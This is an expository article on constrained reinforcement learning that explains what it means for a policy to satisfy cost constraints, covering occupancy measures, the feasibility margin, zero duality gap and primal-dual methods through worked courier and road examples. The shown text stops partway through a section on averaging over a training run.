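# How a policy from constrained reinforcement learning is shown to satisfy its constraints, and when that amounts to a safety guarantee

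## Constrained Markov decision processes and what it means to satisfy a constraint

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, a cost, and limits how much of it the agent may incur on average. For a delivery robot, the reward might count parcels delivered and the cost might count collisions. Some training algorithms come with a proof that the behaviour they produce stays within the limit. Researchers often call these proofs safety guarantees, but how much safety they provide depends on exactly what is proved and under what assumptions.

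The mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (where the robot is, what it carries), a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, a probability for each action. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The expected return of a policy is then

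J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and the expectation E averages over the random start, the random transitions and the random actions. One unit of reward at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions and a limit for each. The standard reference is Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, who treats a single controller with several objectives, one to optimise and the others to hold within bounds. His objectives are things like delays, losses and throughput, which are closer to a network engineer's worries than to a safety researcher's. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, carried the framework over to neural network policies. In their notation J_C(π) is the expected discounted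 total of the cost C, computed exactly as J(π) is for the reward, and d is the limit. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy is feasible if its true expected costs are all at or below their limits. Each true expected cost J_C(π) is a property of the policy and its environment, and an experimenter can only estimate it from finitely many runs.

Theorists often require a utility to reach a threshold b instead of limiting a cost, as Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) do in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* and Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*. If the utility g lies between 0 and 1, the two forms are interchangeable, because 1 − g is then a cost and "utility at least b" becomes "cost at most 1/(1 − γ) − b".

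### Why a limit and not a penalty

An obvious alternative is to subtract the cost from the reward and run ordinary reinforcement learning on r − wC, for some fixed weight w. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that a designer cannot tell before training which weight will give the safety level they want. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced their paper, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough, the car profits from driving recklessly despite the fines. With a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

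Searching for the right weight by hand can also take many training runs. In *Position*, a paper about deep learning in general, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) replicate a case in which a neural network may keep at most half of its parameters. Finding a weight that met this target took seven full training runs, two to find a range containing it and five to narrow that range, whereas a constrained method can meet the target in one. Their more fundamental objection is that penalty weights make it harder to hold developers accountable. A limit has the same units as the quantity it limits, so an outsider can check it, and anyone who relaxes it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

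Ramirez and colleagues allow that a penalty may work better than a constraint for a soft preference. Using a constraint also requires someone to write the cost function and choose the limit d. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost.

### The courier

For example, a courier makes one delivery after another and always faces the same choice between riding fast and riding slow, so there is a single state. Riding fast has reward 1 and cost 1, where the cost represents accident risk in some unit. Riding slow has reward 0 and cost 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost limit d is 3.

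Always riding fast brings a return of 10 and a cost of 10, which is 7 over the limit. Always riding slow is feasible and earns nothing. Suppose instead that the courier rides fast with probability p at each step. The expected cost is

J_C = p + 0.9p + 0.81p + … = 10p,

so the limit of 3 requires p ≤ 0.3. The return is 10p as well, so the best choice is p = 0.3 exactly, for a return of 3. The best policy tosses a (biased) coin.

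Ordinary MDPs don't need this randomness, because some optimal policy always picks one action per state with certainty, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains. Constrained MDPs need only a limited amount of it. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal stationary policy (one that looks only at the current state) needs at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. The courier has one constraint and uses one extra action.

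No fixed penalty per unit of cost makes this policy the only optimal one. Riding fast every time is best when the penalty is below 1, and riding slow every time is best when it is above 1. At exactly 1, every policy has a penalized return of zero, including those that violate the constraint.

The courier has to randomize because its policy depends only on the current state. If it could also count steps, it could ride slow for the first twelve and fast from then on, without randomizing. Its discounted cost would be 10 × 0.9¹² ≈ 2.82, which is under the limit. This policy is feasible even though the courier ends up riding fast forever, a slightly uncomfortable result of discounting, which gives the early steps most of the weight.

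When a problem has more than one state, whether a policy is feasible can depend on the distribution of starting states as well as on the policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a small example with two states, left and right. Put in terms of costs, an agent on the left can stay there at no cost or cross over at a cost of 1, and an agent on the right collects a credit of 1 (a cost of −1). The limit on expected cost is 0, and only the first step counts. Crossing earns reward, so the agent should cross as often as the limit allows. If it starts on the left with probability β, and β is above one half, it may cross from there with probability at most (1 − β)/β, which is 0.25 for β = 0.8. If the same policy is used where every run starts on the left, its expected cost is 0.25, which is over the limit.

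### The feasibility margin

Many of the proofs need more than the existence of a feasible policy. They need one with room to spare. The feasibility margin ζ, which optimisation theorists call the Slater constant, is the largest gap that any policy can leave between its expected cost and the limit:

ζ = max over π of ( d − J_C(π) ).

The gap is largest when the courier rides slow every time, so ζ = 3. If the limit were 0, riding slow every time would still be feasible, but ζ would be 0.

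With several constraints, a single policy must leave room under all the limits at once. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) therefore takes each policy's smallest gap over all constraints, and then the policy for which that smallest gap is largest. The largest gap can be zero even when each constraint alone leaves room. Suppose the courier also has a lateness cost of 1 for each slow ride and 0 for each fast one, with a limit of 7. Expected lateness is 10(1 − p), so p must be at least 0.3. Alone, the accident limit allows a margin of up to 3 and the lateness limit a margin of up to 7. Together they allow only p = 0.3, so ζ is 0.

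Ding and colleagues call a positive margin a mild assumption, because designers usually know of some policy that meets the constraints with slack. That seems right when doing nothing is a harmless option. It is less obvious when meeting one limit makes another harder to meet, as with accidents and lateness here.

### Five statements that go by one name

Researchers use "satisfies the constraint" to mean at least five different things. In the table, π_1, …, π_T are the policies that occur during training, and π̂ is the policy that training returns.

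| Statement | In symbols | A courier that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact feasibility | J_C(π̂) ≤ d | Rides fast with probability 0.30 |
| ε-feasibility | J_C(π̂) ≤ d + ε | Rides fast with probability 0.31, for ε = 0.1 |
| Feasibility with probability 1 − δ | Pr[ J_C(π̂) ≤ d ] ≥ 1 − δ | Training ends at 0.29 in 19 repetitions out of 20 and at 0.50 in the other, for δ = 0.05 |
| Feasibility of an average | average of J_C(π_t) ≤ d | Of ten training policies, three always ride fast and seven always ride slow |
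| Feasibility throughout training | J_C(π_t) ≤ d for every t | Training starts at 0 and climbs towards 0.30 without passing it |

Vaswani and colleagues show that requiring exact feasibility rather than ε-feasibility makes learning harder, even when ε is small. They call the two requirements strict and relaxed feasibility, and they study an agent that can query a simulator of an unknown environment. If the agent may exceed the limit by ε, it needs about as many samples as it would with no constraint. If it may not exceed the limit at all, it inherently needs more, and the number grows as 1/ζ² as the margin ζ shrinks. Whether an excess of ε is tolerable is a separate question that depends on what the cost counts, since the same ε could be a tenth of a scratched bumper or a tenth of a death.

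The probability 1 − δ is about luck in training. Unrepresentative data can lead an algorithm to a bad policy, and δ caps how often that happens over imagined repetitions of the whole training process. Any one finished policy is either feasible or not, and δ gives no hint as to which. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, are careful about this. Their theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, and what then holds is a bound on expected cost, which an individual run may exceed. (Capping the cost of every run with probability 1 is a different problem, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists under its own heading.)

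A claim that an average is feasible is the statement most likely to mislead someone who reads only the abstract. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues returns a mixture policy, which picks one of the training policies at random at the start of a run and follows it throughout. The expected cost of the mixture is the average of the individual policies' costs, so if that average is within the limit, the mixture is itself a feasible policy, even though some of its members may not be. In the table's example, three of the ten policies exceed the limit by 7. If training stops on one of those three, the last iterate (the single policy that training ends with) is badly infeasible, and an engineer in a hurry will deploy the last iterate rather than the mixture.

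How violation is measured can hide this. Ding and colleagues average the constraint values over all iterations before replacing negative results with 0, so slack at one iteration cancels excess at another. For the ten couriers, this gives a violation of 0, while averaging the excesses alone gives 2.1.

Feasibility throughout training matters when the agent learns in the physical world, because a collision during training can do as much damage as one after deployment. A proof about the returned policy doesn't cover the policies run during training. Achiam and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, in which each update may overshoot the limit by a bounded amount. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm runs keeps the expected cost within the limit, starting from the first episode.

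Most theorems combine several of these statements. Vaswani and colleagues guarantee that, with probability 1 − δ, a mixture policy is ε-feasible or exactly feasible, depending on the settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) has the same combination for an agent that must learn by acting in the environment, without a simulator. What a paper has proved depends on which policy the theorem refers to, how large ε is, and which event has probability δ.

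### Premises

Under each of these guarantees, the cost stays within the limit if certain premises hold. Vignola and colleagues note that no policy can be certified safe without structural assumptions about the unknown environment. Their assumptions include Gaussian noise, a prior model with a known error bound, and at least one policy whose cost stays below the limit by a margin in every environment the prior model allows.

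The premises differ from paper to paper but fall into a few groups. The model of the environment must be accurate, or the data representative of it. The optimiser must have solved the problems that the proof assumes it has solved. The policy class must contain a good feasible policy, or something close to one; Ding and colleagues' bounds for restricted classes hold only up to an extra error term. The cost function must measure the harm that people want to limit. The policy, the distribution of starting states and the transition probabilities must be the same in deployment as in the proof.

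## Why an exact solution meets its constraints

Suppose the designer knows the transition probabilities and can choose any policy, and the computer solves the optimisation problem without error. The constrained problem then becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve, and a policy computed from the solution keeps its true expected cost within the limit. The step from solution to policy needs a proof, because the program bounds the cost of a table of numbers, while the robot runs a policy derived from that table.

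### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy records how the policy divides its time. For each state s and action a it is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) ( Pr[s₀ = s, a₀ = a] + γ Pr[s₁ = s, a₁ = a] + γ² Pr[s₂ = s, a₂ = a] + … ).

Early steps weigh more, as they do in the return, and the factor 1 − γ scales the entries to sum to 1. A courier that rides fast with probability 0.3 has an occupancy of 0.3 for fast and 0.7 for slow.

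Collecting the terms of the return by state and action, instead of by time step, gives

J(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ) and J_C(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) C(s, a) / (1 − γ),

with both sums over all state-action pairs. Return and cost are therefore linear in ρ.

Not every table of shares belongs to a policy, since an agent can't spend half its time in a state that it can't reach. A table must satisfy the flow equations, one for each state s:

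Σ_a ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′).

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left side is the share of time spent in s. On the right, the first term accounts for the initial step and the second for all later visits. Each later visit follows a state-action pair one step earlier, so it is weighted by an extra factor of γ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the equation as conservation of flow, meaning that the process enters each state at the same discounted rate as it leaves.

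The constrained problem is now to choose non-negative numbers ρ(s, a) that

maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) subject to the flow equations and Σ ρ(s, a) C(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d.

The problem is a linear program because everything in it is linear in the unknowns. It has one unknown per state-action pair, one equation per state and one inequality per cost limit. As *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, the tables that satisfy the flow equations form a convex polytope, which is a flat-sided body that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each cost limit cuts off part of this polytope along another flat face.

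The program is easy to solve only because it allows policies to randomise. If a policy must always take the same action in a given state, deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. The proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses a map of N towns. Each town is a state, each road out of it is an action, and the agent starts in town A and earns 1 whenever it leaves A. A policy without randomness earns exactly 1/(1 − γ^N) if and only if it visits every town exactly once before returning to A. An upper and a lower bound on earnings can together require exactly this value, so that a feasible policy exists only if such a tour does. Deciding whether the tour exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

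### From the table back to a policy

Let ρ be any table that satisfies the flow equations, and write ρ(s) for Σ_a ρ(s, a), the share of time in state s. Define a policy by division:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / ρ(s).

Where ρ(s) is 0, π can assign any action. An agent that follows π has occupancy measure exactly ρ. The argument for this has four steps.

1. By construction ρ(s′, a′) = ρ(s′) π(a′ | s′). Put this into the flow equations, and they become ρ(s) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} ρ(s′) P_π(s | s′), where P_π(s | s′) is the chance that an agent following π moves from s′ to s.
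2. The policy π also has a true occupancy measure, ρ_π. Its state shares ρ_π(s) satisfy the same equations, because every policy's do.
3. The equations have only one solution. The difference δ between two solutions would satisfy δ(s) = γ Σ_{s′} δ(s′) P_π(s | s′). Moving between states cannot increase the sum of the absolute values of δ, so that sum would be at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the sum is 0.
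4. Hence ρ(s) = ρ_π(s) in every state. Multiplying both sides by π(a | s) gives ρ(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a).

So the true cost of π is Σ ρ(s, a) C(s, a) / (1 − γ), which the program constrains to be at most d. The policy therefore satisfies the constraint exactly, with no error tolerance ε or failure probability δ.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* applies the same argument to the occupancy measure of an arbitrary policy, even one that remembers its whole history, and concludes that a stationary policy with that occupancy measure always exists. The courier that rides slowly for twelve steps and fast from then on spends a discounted share of 0.9¹² ≈ 0.282 of its time riding fast. A courier that chooses at random at every step, riding fast with that probability, has the same expected return and cost. Restricting the search to stationary policies therefore loses nothing, at least in expected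 totals.

*Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates a textbook theorem by Puterman that stationary policies and occupancy measures correspond one-to-one. This is correct when the agent visits every state. Policies that differ only in states they never visit share one occupancy measure, and the linear program does not determine what they do in those states. This is harmless if the premises hold. But if the real transition probabilities differ from the assumed ones, the agent may reach one of those states, where the program does not restrict its actions.

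The division also works on tables that violate the flow equations, but the resulting policy then does not reproduce the table. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) separates extracting a policy, which is possible from any table, from reproducing the table, which requires an admissible one. The argument in step 3 also bounds the discrepancy. If the errors in the flow equations add up to e in absolute value, the table and the policy's true occupancy measure differ by at most e/(1 − γ) in total. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, the true expected cost can then differ from the cost the program computes by up to e/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9 that is 100e, so if a solver stops with a total error of 0.001 in the flow equations, the expected cost could be off by up to 0.1.

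### The road and the ditch

A vehicle is either on the road or in the ditch. On the road, it can drive fast or slow. Driving fast has reward 1 and slides the vehicle into the ditch with probability 0.1. Driving slow has reward 0.5 and keeps it on the road. A step in the ditch has cost 1 and no reward, and the vehicle returns to the road at the next step. The vehicle starts on the road, γ is 0.9, and the limit d is 0.45.

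Let x be the share of time spent driving fast, y the share spent driving slow and z the share spent in the ditch. The flow equation for the ditch is z = 0.9 × 0.1x = 0.09x. The shares add up to 1, so y = 1 − 1.09x, and the flow equation for the road then holds automatically. One number, x, fixes the whole table:

J_C = 10z = 0.9x and J = 10(x + 0.5y) = 5 + 4.55x.

The return grows with x, and the limit of 0.45 allows x up to 0.5, so the solution is x = 0.5, y = 0.455 and z = 0.045. Dividing x by x + y gives the policy's probability of driving fast on the road, which is 0.5/0.955 ≈ 0.524.

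| Policy on the road | Share fast | Share slow | Share in ditch | Expected cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Fast with probability 0.524 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 7.28 |
| Always fast | 0.917 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.826 | 9.17 |

The cost can be confirmed without occupancy measures. Let K be the expected discounted cost starting from the road. The cost starting from the ditch is then 1 + 0.9K. Under the policy in the middle row, the vehicle slides with probability 0.0524 at each step on the road, so K = 0.9 × [0.0524 × (1 + 0.9K) + 0.9476K]. Solving for K gives 0.45, up to rounding.

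The polytope here is a line segment whose ends are the first and last rows of the table. Borkar (1988) proved in *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes* that the corners of such a set always come from deterministic policies, and an ordinary MDP has an optimum at one of them. The cost limit cuts the segment in the middle and creates a new corner there, which is why the constrained optimum has to randomise. The best feasible deterministic policy always chooses slow and has a return of 5.

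### Why the same problem is not convex in the policy

The linear program needs a table with an entry for every state-action pair, and for a robot with a camera that table would be too large to write down. Most algorithms therefore adjust the policy directly, but the problem is no longer linear when written in terms of the policy.

Even on the road, cost is not proportional to the probability p of driving fast. It is 0.9p/(1 + 0.09p), because a vehicle that slides often has less time on the road to slide again. The limit of 0.45 is 54.5% of the cost of always driving fast, but setting p to 0.545 gives a cost of about 0.468, which exceeds the limit.

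When a policy makes more than one decision, the set of feasible policies can be non-convex. Suppose a robot opens a door with probability p. If it does, it reaches a second door, which it opens with probability q. Opening the second door has a cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0, so without discounting the expected cost is pq. If the limit is 0.2, the policy with p = 1 and q = 0 and the policy with p = 0 and q = 1 are both feasible, since each has an expected cost of 0. The policy halfway between them, with p = q = 0.5, has an expected cost of 0.25 and is infeasible.

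Averaging the two occupancy measures gives a different policy. The robot with p = 0 never reaches the second door, so what it would do there doesn't affect its occupancy measure. The average gives p = 0.5 and q = 0, with a cost of 0. The cost and return of an average of two occupancy measures are always exactly halfway between those of the originals.

Ding and colleagues work directly with policies, where the return is not concave in the policy and the feasible set is not convex. The Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for handling constraints, does not work in general for problems of this kind.

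### The duality gap is zero

A Lagrange multiplier λ is a price per unit of cost. The penalised return, or Lagrangian, is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ ( J_C(π) − d ).

Let D(λ) be the largest penalised return L(π, λ) that any policy π achieves with multiplier λ. For a feasible policy, the bracket in L(π, λ) is zero or negative, so L(π, λ) is at least J(π). D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible return for every λ ≥ 0. Minimising D over λ ≥ 0 gives the tightest of these bounds, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best feasible return.

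In the road example, D(0) is 9.17, the return without any limit. D(2) is about 8.42 and D(8) is 8.6. D reaches its minimum of 7.28 at λ* ≈ 5.06. This equals the best return that the linear program found, so the duality gap is zero.

This minimisation is attractive because D is convex in λ even when the original problem is not convex in the policy, and because λ has only one component per constraint, however large the policy is. But a non-convex problem normally has a positive duality gap, which means that the best bound is strictly higher than the return of any feasible policy. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap is zero in constrained reinforcement learning if rewards and costs are bounded and the feasibility margin ζ is positive. Their theorem allows continuous states and actions.

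The proof concerns how the best return changes with the cost limit. Let v(c) be the best return of any policy whose expected cost is at most c. Optimisation theorists call v the perturbation function. The actual problem has limit d, so its value is v(d). In the road example, v(c) = 5 + 5.06c until c reaches 0.826, after which the limit no longer matters and v stays at 9.17.

Paternain and colleagues first show that v is concave, meaning that its graph never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. They take two limits c₁ and c₂, with best policies π₁ and π₂, and mix the policies' occupancy measures in proportions w and 1 − w. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so the mixture is the occupancy measure of some policy. Because return and cost are linear in ρ, this policy earns w v(c₁) + (1 − w) v(c₂) and costs at most w c₁ + (1 − w) c₂. The best policy under the limit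 w c₁ + (1 − w) c₂ earns at least as much, so v is concave. The problem with the two doors does not arise because the proof mixes occupancy measures instead of averaging the policies themselves.

From concavity, Paternain and colleagues pass to a zero gap by a standard theorem of convex analysis. With one constraint the reason is easy to see. A straight line that touches a concave graph at d lies on or above it everywhere else. Call the slope of that line λ*:

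v(c) ≤ v(d) + λ* (c − d) for every c.

The slope cannot be negative, because a looser limit never lowers the best return. Now take any policy π, feasible or not. By the definition of v, it earns at most v(J_C(π)). Setting c = J_C(π) and rearranging gives

J(π) − λ* ( J_C(π) − d ) ≤ v(d).

The left side is the penalised return L(π, λ*). It is at most v(d) for every policy, so D(λ*) ≤ v(d). Since D is never lower than v(d), the two are equal. With several constraints, the line becomes a plane with one slope for each limit.

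The multiplier is thus the rate at which the best return rises as the limit loosens. On the road it is 4.55/0.9 ≈ 5.06, because each unit of x adds 4.55 to the return and 0.9 to the cost. Comparing the two actions gives the same value. If we subtract λ for each unit of cost and leave out the constant λd, a vehicle that always drives slowly has a penalised return of 5 from the road and 0.9 × 5 − λ = 4.5 − λ from the ditch. Driving fast once gains 0.5 immediately but, with a discounted probability of 0.09, replaces the 5 with 4.5 − λ, an expected loss of 0.09 × (0.5 + λ). The gain equals the expected loss when λ ≈ 5.06.

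Paternain and colleagues also computed the duality gap in a small gridworld. An agent had to cross from left to right over one of two bridges, and the shorter route used a bridge marked unsafe. The agent had to avoid that bridge with probability 99%. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact optimal policy for every penalty weight, the gap effectively vanished. When a single approximate policy-gradient step replaced the exact solution, the gap closed more slowly, and in that case it is guaranteed only to come close to zero. One gridworld experiment adds little to a proof, but it illustrates how much the practical use of the theorem depends on solving the penalised problem well.

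Perhaps the weakest point in the published proof is its use of a theorem of Borkar to show that the set of occupancy measures is convex. Borkar assumes a countable set of states, but the states in Paternain and colleagues' proof form a continuum. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) supplies the missing step by showing that, in much more general state spaces, any policy has the same occupancy measure as some randomised stationary policy. Convexity follows because an agent can toss a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow throughout, and some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure as that agent.

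### What the feasibility margin does

If the margin ζ is positive, some policy keeps its cost strictly below d. The graph of v then extends to both sides of d, so a line that touches it at d has a finite slope. If d is instead the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, the graph begins at d and may rise vertically from there.

Suppose a courier can choose any speed u between 0 and 1, with reward u and cost u² at each step, and the cost limit d is 0. Only u = 0 is feasible, and its return is 0. With a multiplier λ of at least one half, the best speed is 1/(2λ), and the penalised return with γ = 0.9 is 2.5/λ. This approaches 0 as λ rises but never reaches it, so no finite multiplier is optimal. Raising d slightly above 0 makes the optimal multiplier finite but large, at 5 for d = 0.1 and 50 for d = 0.001. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, gives the general argument that a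 positive margin rules out a vertical supporting plane.

With finitely many states and actions, the margin matters less, because the problem is then a linear program and the duality theorem for linear programs needs only a feasible solution. On the road with d = 0, the vehicle must always drive slow, so the margin is zero, but the duality gap is still zero. However, every value of the multiplier λ from 5.06 upwards is optimal, so λ* has no upper bound. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) likewise assumes only that a feasible policy exists for its duality theorem, and adds the assumption of a positive margin later to bound the multiplier.

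That bound takes one line. Let π̄ be a policy whose cost is d − ζ. Its return is at most v(d − ζ), so putting c = d − ζ into the inequality for the touching line gives J(π̄) ≤ v(d) − λ*ζ, or

λ* ≤ ( v(d) − J(π̄) ) / ζ.

Ding and colleagues prove this bound for every optimal multiplier. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most 1/(1 − γ), so λ* is at most 1/((1 − γ)ζ). With several constraints, the same bound holds for the sum of the multipliers if π̄ leaves room ζ under every limit.

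On the road, always driving slow leaves a margin of 0.45 and earns 5, so the first form of the bound is (7.275 − 5)/0.45 ≈ 5.06. This equals λ* exactly because v is a straight line between the two limits. The cruder form, which can be computed without knowing v(d), is 10/0.45 ≈ 22.2.

The bound matters because many algorithms keep λ below a ceiling while they search for its best value. If the ceiling in the road example were 3, always driving fast would remain the best response for every permitted λ, and its cost of 0.826 would exceed the limit of 0.45. A ceiling of 22.2 is high enough, but computing it requires a value for ζ. Yu and colleagues assume that the learner knows ζ, though not a policy that attains it.

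In some applications the margin is obvious from the design. *LOLLA* (2026), a paper on wireless links, trains a controller that chooses how densely to encode data, under a limit on the rate of transmission errors. The most cautious setting produces almost no errors, so always choosing it gives a margin of nearly the whole limit. In other cases, such as the courier's accident and lateness limits, somebody has to work out the margin, and overestimating ζ makes the ceiling too low.

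### Where the argument extends and where it breaks

The proof uses three facts: return and cost are linear in the same occupancy measure, the set of these measures is convex, and there is a margin. The rewards can be almost any bounded functions of state and action. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses this freedom to give bad steps more weight than good ones. It replaces each reward with one that is capped at a threshold and magnifies shortfalls below it. As long as the threshold is fixed, the new reward is still a bounded function of state and action, so the theorem of Paternain and colleagues applies unchanged.

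The first fact fails when the costs have different discount factors. If one cost uses γ = 0.9 and another uses γ = 0.99, each has its own occupancy measure, and no single table makes both costs linear. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites Feinberg's 2000 result that checking feasibility is then NP-hard in general, when the number of constraints grows with the number of states.

Strong duality can also fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain. In robust constrained reinforcement learning, the designer knows only a range for each probability and judges a policy by its worst case. The environment with the lowest return may not be the one with the highest cost, and both may change with the policy. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, which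 closes when the range shrinks to a single value. This is a problem for safety applications, because the designers who most need protection against a wrong model can't rely on strong duality.

With long-run averages, the set of occupancy measures that stationary policies can achieve may not be convex. For example, suppose an agent in one of two rooms can stay or move to the other at each step. If it tosses a coin once to choose a room and then stays there for good, it spends, on average over the coin toss, half its time staying in each room and a vanishing share moving. No stationary policy achieves exactly that, because it must keep moving now and then to divide its time, and each move takes up a step. It can get as close as it likes by moving ever more rarely. The set therefore lacks some points on its boundary and is not convex. Yu and colleagues prove that the gap is still zero for a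 broad class of such problems with finitely many states and actions, because the set contains the interior and all the corners of the polytope.

### Equal values, but not yet a policy

For the discounted problem with known transition probabilities, the theorem equates the best return within the limit with the minimum of D. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that this seems to make a constrained problem no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the simple task of finding λ*. Paternain and colleagues caution that computing D already requires a maximisation over policies that is intractable in general. Ding and colleagues object that the algorithm built on the theorem assumes access to an oracle for that non-convex maximisation.

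Even a perfect oracle and the exact λ* do not determine which policy to run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that several policies may maximise the penalised return at the same λ. In the road example, every policy maximises it at λ* ≈ 5.06, including those that break the limit. The same happens in the courier example at a penalty of 1.

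## Turning Lagrange multipliers into a feasible policy

Minimising D produces a number, but the designer needs a policy. For the courier, the best penalised return at multiplier λ is

D(λ) = 10 − 7λ up to λ = 1, and D(λ) = 3λ from there on.

The first line represents always riding fast, and its slope is −7 because that policy's cost is 7 units over the limit. The second represents always riding slow, and its slope is 3 because the cost is 3 units under the limit. The lines meet at λ* = 1, where D correctly gives the best feasible return, 3. But every policy has the same Lagrangian value at λ*, so a solver given λ* may still output a policy with a cost of 10.

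The best feasible policy π* always maximises the penalised return at λ*. Its return is v(d) and its cost is within the limit, so its penalised return is at least v(d), which is also the most that any policy can achieve at λ*. But other policies may tie with it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* argues that such ties must be common, because π* often has to randomise, while the penalised problem at λ* is an ordinary MDP and so also has a deterministic optimal policy.

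*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the expectation that the right multipliers turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one. It allows an exception for extreme limits. If the courier's limit were 0, any multiplier above 1 would produce the right policy, and if the limit were above 10, a multiplier of 0 would produce it.

### The monitoring problem

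The failure is easier to see with two constraints. In the monitoring problem of *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, an agent moves between three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1 and at least a third in R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. Time is measured as the undiscounted long-run share of steps. An agent that chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

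Because these constraints require a minimum, the multipliers act as bonuses instead of penalties. A step in R0 earns a reward of 1, a step in R1 earns λ₁ and a step in R2 earns λ₂. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent does best by repeatedly moving in and out of R0. It then spends half its time in R0 and at best a quarter in each of R1 and R2. If the larger bonus is above 1, the agent goes to that region and stays there, so its long-run share of time in the other bonus region is zero. If both bonuses equal 1, every step earns the same reward and every policy is optimal.

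One approach is to adjust the bonuses, raising λ₁ whenever the agent has spent too little time in R1 and lowering it otherwise. In a simulation of 1,000 rollouts of ten steps each, the agent's probability of staying in R1 jumped from 0 to 1 when λ₁ rose above 1, and the coin-tossing policy never appeared. None of the individual policies was right, but the changing multipliers switched the agent between them in the right proportions. Averaged over all the rollouts, the agent spent a third of its time in R1, as the constraint required.

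### Averaging over the training run

The simplest repair is to use those proportions. A primal-dual algorithm alternates between improving the policy (the primal variable) at the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier (the dual variable). One version, which Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, analyse, does the following in round k:

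π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) exp( η₁ Q_k(s, a) )

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + η₂ ( J_C(π_k) − d ), cut off below at 0 and above at a ceiling U.

Here Q_k(s, a) is the expected penalised return from taking action a in state s and following π_k afterwards, with λ_k subtracted from the reward for each unit of cost. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and η₁ and η₂ are step sizes. Actions with a high penalised return become more likely, and the multiplier rises whenever the policy's cost exceeds the limit.

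Suppose, for simplicity, that the courier responds perfectly to each multiplier instead of gradually, and that it rides slow when it is indifferent. Let η₂ be 0.1 and let λ start at 0. The courier rides fast and exceeds the limit by 7, so λ rises to 0.7. λ then cycles through 0.7, 1.4, 1.1, 0.8, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.0. In each cycle, the courier rides fast in the three rounds when λ is below 1 and slow in the other seven. The average cost is 3, which is the limit.

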